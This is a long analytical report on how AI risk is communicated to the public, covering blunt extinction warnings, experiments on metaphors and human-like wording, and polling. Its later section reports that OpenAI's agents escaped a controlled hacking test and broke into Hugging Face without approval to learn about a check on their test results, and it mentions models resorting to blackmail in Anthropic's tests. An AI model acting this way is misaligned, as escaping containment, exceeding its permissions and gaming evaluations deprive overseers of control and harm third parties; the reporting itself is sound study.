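Neither experiment tested whether people turn away from a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people do this with warnings about AI, and their survey fits the idea poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which don't. The self-reference effect explains the ranking more easily, because most people have a job or know a child. Trippenbach and colleagues' advice could therefore be right even if the theory about death is wrong.

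### The case for saying it plainly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite approach in 2025, titling their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a New York Times bestseller, according to Persuasion.

Shortly before publication, Soares gave his reasons in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful too. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

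He also argues that a softened warning doesn't fit the measures that go with it. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares summarizes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, and asks why its supporters would want a yearly report if they believed that AI might kill everyone. He thinks politicians noticed the mismatch and concluded that the bill was an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. David Sacks later made much the same accusation against Anthropic.

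A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had required even less. Soares accepts that the bill's failure is consistent with both views and so doesn't show which is right.

Soares's other evidence is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. People who agree to read and endorse a book are also far from representative of voters. The endorsements show that some serious people will accept a blunt warning, but not that bluntness works better than the alternative.

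Soares also objects to a cautious argument people sometimes make, that even a tiny chance of disaster from AI deserves attention because the harm would be so great. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he wrote that this argument does "a bunch of damage", since hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny. A speaker who believes the chance is 20% but argues as if it were tiny misreports her own view.

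By March 2026, blunt warnings seemed to have lost the public's attention. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by recalling the petitions and speeches of 2023. According to the introduction, people then started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

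### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that many of those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him calling Anthropic's strategy of racing ahead of less careful companies a "hubristic gamble". He asked for agreements between the labs, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable.

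Axios counted 142 million views within about a day and a half. Members of Congress from both parties reacted. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Soares had earlier quoted Cruz as an example of a politician who saw AI regulation only as an obstacle in the race with China.

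This is the best public evidence that a blunt warning can reach people who have ignored careful ones. But a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the figure doesn't show how many people believed it. It is also hard to separate the effect of Coxon's words from that of his circumstances. He had just given up a job and unvested shares, Anthropic was about to sell stock to the public, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Washington. Axios points out that Dario Amodei and others had issued similar warnings for years, so the messenger and the timing may have mattered more than the wording.

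Amodei's reply gives some support to Soares's complaint about softened language. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. If so, an employee's seven posts gave readers a more direct account of the chief executive's fears than his own long essays had.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon the next day. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* stresses that the figure is his own, not the company's, and that he later described the risk from today's models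 as low. In a follow-up quoted in Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he said his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

The follow-up made his warning much easier to understand. Someone who read only the first post might have thought the chatbot on her phone had a one in ten chance of killing her.

### What happens when people hear the argument

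In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how an hour of plain speaking affected an audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than other kinds of AI would. The audience then asked questions.

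About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The mean answer rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

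| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them or if newcomers are the easiest people to sway. Their confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.3 for the whole audience. Only two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, too few to show that expertise makes people sceptical. The survey included no questions about what people had understood, so it doesn't show whether those who changed their minds were well informed or merely persuaded.

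The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who avoid the subject of death presumably stayed away, so the study can't test whether blunt language drives people away. The study had no comparison group, and people answered immediately after the event. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and the speaker, Soares, was also one of the two researchers. The study shows that a willing audience can listen to the bluntest version of the argument for an hour and come away slightly more convinced.

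Older polls suggest that an argument's effect depends heavily on its context. In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked about 570 Americans to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short written argument that AI is dangerous, and then estimate the chance again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the result as "small and scrappy".

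The first poll listed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by only about 1.3 points.

Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, but estimates there went up. One likely reason is that Soares was on stage to answer them, whereas nobody answered them in the poll. The audiences were also very different, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a lab leader risks little by mentioning the best objections, provided he replies to them.

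The main poll gives reason to be cautious about small changes in such estimates. The researchers included, as a control, a fake argument that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was among the three worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut his estimate from 26% to 0%.

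The real arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents did less well, and the appeal to expert opinion, which public warnings use constantly, did worst. That argument said experts put a substantial probability on extinction, "e.g. 5%". Many participants had already given a higher figure, so the experts' number may have reassured them, as a reader of the article suggested.

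### What a listener can do with "more than 10%"

People who discuss AI often call such an estimate a "P(doom)", the probability of doom. A listener can tell from Hubinger's figure that he doesn't consider the danger remote. Most people insure their homes against fire, even though the chance of one is much lower than one in ten. If he had said only something like "AI could kill us all", a listener could think he considered the danger almost impossible, or so unlikely that only the scale of the harm made it matter.

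His number is much harder to compare with anyone else's. Business Today compared it with Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% without saying what period Hinton's figure covers, and concluded that "nobody knows" who is right. Other well-known estimates are answers to different questions.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | Above 10% |
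| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts' US participants, 2024 | Extinction or substantial disempowerment | None | Humanity develops very advanced AI | Median 11%, mean 24% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |

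The missing assumption matters most for Hubinger's estimate. If he expects governments to slow the labs down, his estimate would be higher for a world where they don't. A senator deciding whether to vote for a law that slows the labs down would need both figures.

The way a survey asks the question also changes the answer. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose a range by pressing a button than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the buttons included options such as "under 1%". The median American in those polls gave 11% before reading any argument, which is close to Hubinger's figure. Few people who say there is a one in nine chance of disaster live as though they believe it. A listener may accept Hubinger's number without feeling she has learned anything.

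Later events won't show whether he was right, either, because nobody would be left to check after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for a lower forecast over a higher one. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by September 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give the lower forecast a 52% chance of being the better one.

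Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that people in Hubinger's position should stop giving numbers. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks most people take a senior researcher's "10%" as an expert measurement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving "a made-up probability".

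He is right that the number reflects personal judgement and that many listeners won't realise this. But without the number, they would have to guess how likely Hubinger thinks the disaster is. Hubinger can keep listeners from mistaking the number for a measurement by saying that it is his own guess and explaining what he based it on.

Splitting the number into parts would help more. For illustration, a researcher might see a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036, a 40% chance that nobody can control it if it does, and a 50% chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence kills everyone. These multiply to 10%. A listener who sees only a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2036 can substitute her own figure and get 2%. She can also see which developments should change the estimate, such as AI systems doing more of the work of building AI.

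It would also show where experts disagree. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people think catastrophe is impossible. Another wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" A third thought the most pressing danger was corporations that use AI unethically. Two of these people might give the same low probability of catastrophe for different reasons.

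### Mobilising people or informing them

The two remedies differ mainly over what a warning is for. Trippenbach and colleagues want people to pressure politicians, so they look for the message most likely to produce a petition or a phone call. Their method would rank a false message first if people found it compelling. Soares also wants action, and he believes blunt warnings will bring it about. But he also thinks people should know what a speaker really believes, and that reason for bluntness would still hold if blunt messages did badly in tests.

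A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might talk about yellow teeth, because they worry him more than cancer does. This is reasonable if he already knows about cancer. If he asks whether smoking could kill him and the doctor keeps talking about his teeth, she has misled him, even though everything she said was true.

A campaign group can choose its subject much as this doctor does. Nobody relies on it for a full account of what AI may do, and a parent who supports chatbot audits gets something she wants even if the campaigners have a larger danger in mind. She might still feel used if she learned that her child's safety was partly a means to another end. The campaigners could avoid that by mentioning the larger danger themselves.

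Lab leaders have less freedom, because the public depends on them to learn what is coming. If Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year but talks to a general audience only about jobs, he leaves out what he considers most important. He could begin with jobs and then state his worst fear, with little risk of making people less concerned about jobs. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms.

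Neither remedy makes a warning clear, however. "AI will take your job" and "AI could kill us all" both leave open which tasks the system will do, how reliably, and by when. Nearby harms do help a speaker who wants people to check his claims. If a lab leader tells a payroll clerk which parts of her work a model will do without help by next December, she knows the work well enough to tell then whether he was right.

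## Whether metaphors and human-like wording change what people believe

Recent experiments only partly support the idea that wording shapes belief, which critics of how lab leaders talk usually assume. These critics think someone who hears that a model "thinks", or that AI is a "country of geniuses", ends up with a different picture of AI from someone who gets the same facts in plainer words. A five-minute video can change how much of a mind people see in a chatbot, but replacing human-like verbs in eight pages of text changes very little.

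### The metaphors people bring themselves

Most people already have a picture of AI before they hear a speech about it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". About 1,000 people a month took part in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, and the sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that a chatbot had probably written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 categories.

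The most common categories of metaphor were tools such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), brains (10%), search engines (9%), assistants (8%), robots (8%) and computers (7%). Friends made up 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. Most of these are a single helpful thing that waits for a request. Amodei's "country" is millions of copies that work for weeks on their own, so he is asking readers to replace their picture of AI.

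Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. More people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. These scores are rough. A language model scored human-likeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", and by that measure gods and animals also rank as fairly human-like.

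Cheng and colleagues also asked how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 categories explained another 3%, and scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence a further 6%. People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it more, and people who called it a thief trusted it less.

This doesn't show that the metaphor caused the trust. An illustrator might call AI a thief because she already distrusts the companies that trained it on her work. People who use more human-like metaphors don't always trust AI more, either. Women and non-binary people used more of these metaphors than men did, but trusted AI less.

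People who work in AI also disagree about which picture is right. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, all from 2018 to 2024. They used software to find recurring topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe three continuing disputes. The first is about method, meaning whether engineers design an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge as companies add computing power. The second is about mind, where views of AI range from a passive tool to a human-like companion. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

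The professionals used these competing pictures to cope with practical problems, such as keeping up with the news, talking to colleagues and family, and deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. A lab leader who calls AI "just a tool" is therefore taking a side in a dispute within the field. But the interviewees were English speakers recruited through LinkedIn events, and the study didn't test whether any of these pictures changes a listener's mind.

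### Presenting a chatbot as a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI. Each person watched one of three videos or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The section that differed presented language models as machines, explaining how they produce text; as tools, describing what they are good for; or as companions with intentions.

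Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but there was none for bodily ones. The overall gap remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the video said. The researchers found the effect again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

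Even the companion group rated emotional capacities at only about 2 out of 7, so probably few of them came away believing that chatbots have feelings. The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings below those of people who had watched no video. Telling people that AI is only a machine may therefore do little to remove an existing impression that it has a mind.

Chen and colleagues found that people who had watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than the companion group did (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). This is surprising because Cheng and colleagues suggest describing AI as a "tool" rather than a "genie" or "god", as they worry that warm, human-like pictures lead to unwarranted trust. One possible reason for the result is that familiar tools such as calculators are almost always right.

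The 2025 experiment also tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on an AI system's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video changed what people believed about the models' minds, but not how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine group was a little more careful when a response contradicted itself, agreeing with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the whole sample.

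### Changing only the words

The companion video made different claims about AI from the other two, so its effect may not come from the metaphor alone. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested anthropomorphic (human-like) language by changing the wording while keeping the claims the same. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from US residents without a background in computer science and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test.

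Each person read 7–8 pages of excerpts from three published articles. Two groups read neutral explanations of language models, and two read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each subject, one group read a version with human-like wording and the other read a plain version. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited warnings about AI, including Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in tests. Their answers showed whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all.

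Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm. They also gave their views on loss of control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The table shows the average change in three of these answers, on five-point scales.

| | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain | Warnings |
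|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Testing can prevent harm and errors | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

The questions on control and testing were different before and after reading, and the later ones on control were more extreme, such as whether people might be unable to turn off advanced AI. The falls in the last row therefore don't mean that reading calmed people down. But every group answered the same questions, so the differences between groups are still informative.

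Averaged over the two subjects, human-like wording changed each of these answers by no more than about 0.03 points. Hou and colleagues assessed these differences using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For AI's effect on society, the results were about eight times as probable if wording makes no difference as if it makes a meaningful one. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers within 10–20 years.

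People who read the human-like versions did not blame the developer less or the AI system more. This is evidence against the common objection that phrases such as "the AI decided" shift blame from the company to the software.

The experiment is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. Hou and colleagues took half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect. On that assumption, the evidence favoured no effect for 7 of the 13 outcomes for the language-model texts. When they assumed effects half that size, it did so for only 2, and the rest became inconclusive. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of a tenth of a point.

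The topic people read about made more difference than the wording. The warnings clearly lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. The two groups that read about language models also ended up more worried about control than the two that read about recommendation systems, with average falls of about 0.35 and 0.72 points. Hou and colleagues didn't test that comparison, and the difference may be due to an article in the language-model texts on how little anyone understands these systems.

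Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. People who read the warnings used more human-like language the second time. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below the paper's own cut-off of 3 for even moderate evidence.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists had a similar dispute over metaphors for crime. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report called crime either a "beast" preying on the city or a "virus" infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. About seven in ten people who read the "beast" version proposed tougher enforcement, compared with just over half of those who read the "virus" version, who were more likely to suggest social reform. Cheng and colleagues still cite this line of research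 as a reason to think metaphors matter.

In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues published four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked about people's preferences beforehand. They found no difference between the effects of "beast" and "virus". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed since their first experiments, so researchers needed to update the policy options they offered. They again found an effect when they used new materials.

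In both the follow-up experiments and the study by Hou and colleagues, a text's topic changed opinions but its wording did not. The crime dispute shows that a metaphor's effect can also depend on the audience's existing views and on which answers researchers let people choose. A single experiment in which a metaphor for AI changed opinions would therefore be weak evidence that the metaphor would work on other audiences or a few years later.

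### Years of repetition

Participants in these experiments read the texts once, but the public has heard for years that models "learn", "think" and "hallucinate". Hou and colleagues suggest that human-like language might influence people gradually. Nearly nine in ten of their participants had already used a chatbot. Eight pages of plain prose could hardly undo what they had already picked up, so the experiment compared people who had seen a lot of human-like language with people who had seen slightly more. An effect too small to detect in one session might also add up over hundreds of articles.

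Some historical evidence supports this idea. Anthis and colleagues recount how the American waste industry once used "resource recovery" to mean both recycling and burning rubbish. Supporters of recycling promoted the phrase "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made recycling's advantages easier to see, and recycling grew rapidly. But a historical case can't separate the effect of a phrase from that of new laws or prices.

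Repetition can also make people stop noticing a metaphor's imagery. Few programmers, for example, picture an insect when they hear "bug". Direct experience of AI may also matter more than descriptions of it. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who then used Theta rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used it. The growth in human-like metaphors between 2023 and 2024 is consistent with an effect of repetition, but chatbots were also improving and spreading then.

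People may also see minds in machines without help from journalists or executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews older research in which viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described a chase, a conflict and an escape. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. If fluent conversation alone can create the impression of a mind, an article's choice of verbs may add little to that impression, even after years of exposure.

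Repeated exposure to human-like wording may mislead the public, but this is only a reasonable guess because nobody has tested the effect of repetition directly. Researchers could do so by giving volunteers a browser extension that rewrites the AI news they read, with human-like wording for half of them and plain wording for the other half, and comparing the two groups' beliefs after a year.

### What a speaker should change

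The clearest measured drawback is that presenting AI as a companion leads people to credit it with more thought and emotion. A speaker who doesn't believe that models have feelings should avoid the word. "Tool" produced more trust than "companion" did, which is a drawback if the speaker wants people to check a model's answers. "Machine" made people slightly warier of contradictory answers. But it may also make the danger harder to imagine when a lab leader is explaining how agents could attack a target that nobody chose. No experiment has tested this.

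Other objections are still supported only by argument. LaCroix and colleagues argue that the public hears the everyday meaning of words such as "reasoning", but they did not test readers. Freire and colleagues suggest that a verb such as "says" encourages people to think of a chatbot as an intentional speaker, though they acknowledge that grammar may not be an independent cause. Hou and colleagues used many human-like words in their texts but didn't ask readers what they took each one to mean. The critics may be right that particular words mislead people, even though such words had no visible effect on views about jobs or control.

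Lab leaders therefore have little reason to remove every human-like verb from a speech, and doing so could even make it less accurate. Hou and colleagues often wrote their plain versions by describing AI as something that people use. If OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident that way, it would have to say that someone used agents to attack Hugging Face, when nobody had told the agents to do it.

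No one has tested the leaders' most striking metaphors. Anthropic could test the "country of geniuses" by giving half of a sample Amodei's list of six properties and the other half the same list with the metaphor added. It could then ask both groups whether such a system would make elementary mistakes, whether its copies would disagree with one another, and whether it would stay in one place. If the metaphor misleads people in the ways a close reading suggests, the group that saw it should get more of these questions wrong.

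## Whether real incidents persuade where executives do not

Lab leaders usually ask the public to rely on their judgement. They argue that they build the most capable systems and see them first, so if they are worried, everyone else should be too. Since July 2026 they have also been able to point to an attack on a real company by a group of AI agents that nobody had told to attack it. If people respond more to events than to executives, a plain account of that attack may persuade them more than another essay from a lab leader.

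### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be controlled. The agents got out and, without human approval, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an operation of about 1,200 agents. Three investigators, publishing with the testing organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI studying some 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their test results, but OpenAI never ran that check.

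### One script with executives, one with the incident

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and a second round on 13 and 20 August. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen, to show which sentences persuade them and which put them off.

The script began with present problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to future catastrophes and ended by asking for regulation. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

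The full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public between the two rounds, so the researchers replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. The researchers had expected that starting with familiar problems would make people take the larger ones seriously, but had not expected to need a real example too.

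The incident seems to have changed what people feared more than what they wanted the government to do. Even in the first round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. One would make labs report worrying incidents, and another would require a "kill switch" to shut down AI in a crisis. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

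These results are suggestive, but the test can't show that the incident made the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe of themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also added an admission that the dangers sound like science fiction, which might have softened a sceptic whether or not an incident followed. There was no control group, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores.

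Engagious doesn't name who paid for the research either. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other, which promised better health and cheaper food, the "opposition". These labels suggest that the client wanted arguments for regulation, but they don't prove it. Such a client would still want to know which arguments fail, and Engagious openly reports that the executives' warnings failed with conservatives.

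Even if the incident did persuade conservatives, there could be several reasons. They may distrust these three men in particular, or find events easier to believe than predictions. They may also have believed the account because OpenAI admitted what its own agents had done, and companies rarely invent embarrassing failures. A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly giving people one of three texts: a warning from Altman, an account of the attack by a neutral narrator, or the same account from Altman. If the two accounts were equally persuasive, the speaker would matter less than the event.

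### Low trust in the people who run AI companies

AI executives start with little public trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people in a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September tended to think companies would not manage AI responsibly by themselves.

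It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face lowered this trust, because there is no earlier figure to compare with the September figures on company leaders. Quinnipiac had published another poll on AI in March, but it asked about trust in the information that AI produces, which 76% said they could trust only some of the time or hardly ever.

Someone who distrusts Altman may still believe his warnings, just as a customer who distrusts a car dealer will probably believe him when he says the brakes are bad, because saying so loses him a sale. But many critics of the labs suspect that fear helps sell the labs' products, so they don't have this reason to believe the warnings.

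### National polls before and after

Between June and October 2026, Americans could have heard about the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slower pace, and his and Altman's appearance before the UN Security Council. Polls from the start and end of that period can show whether opinion changed, provided the pollster asked the same question both times, but they can't separate the effects of these events.

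Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the incident. In its poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September 53% did, a difference well within the margin of error. The large rise came before March, from 44% in April 2025. The question may be a poor test of the incident's effect, though, because someone could be alarmed by agents that hack a software company and still expect them not to affect her daily life.

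Views on the speed of AI are harder to compare. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% of Americans held that view in a poll by The Economist and YouGov. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 64% for a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The difference doesn't show that concern fell over the summer, because AP-NORC draws its participants at random, whereas YouGov relies on people who sign up to answer surveys.

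Opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up for, can give very different results from polls of random samples. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five polls on AI and leaves out all opt-in polls. He cites one opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

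Question wording matters even more when the subject is extinction. The Politico poll in the table comes from a news report, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos comes from another, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The earliest poll is from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

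| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, 2,545 adults | 9–13 October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

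The October figure makes it very doubtful that fear of extinction more than doubled after the attack, though someone who saw only the June and September headlines might conclude that it had. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely.

Jain also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but didn't name it as one of their top two issues. A pollster would need to repeat the question about important issues to find out whether the summer's events persuaded people to act.

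Polls on politics and jobs suggest that attitudes can change considerably without a dramatic incident. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in June 2026, before the attack. Among Republicans it fell from 59% to 49%, and among all adults it stayed at about half. More people also came to expect that AI will reduce the number of jobs. Their share rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 in Quinnipiac's polls, and from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's (2026), which asked about the next ten years.

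The party figures also give some reason to doubt the dial tests. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If the attack on Hugging Face persuades conservatives, the effect hadn't shown up in national polling two months later. Most of them may never have heard a clear account of it, as most of Engagious's participants hadn't. Conservatives had also heard President Trump call warnings about AI a "hoax".

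Some of the autumn answers suggest that people may draw a narrow lesson from the attack. In the October poll, 73% of people, including majorities of every party, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. But that poll has no earlier figure for comparison, and Americans worried about hackers long before AI agents existed. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, although such agents had been the summer's main AI story.

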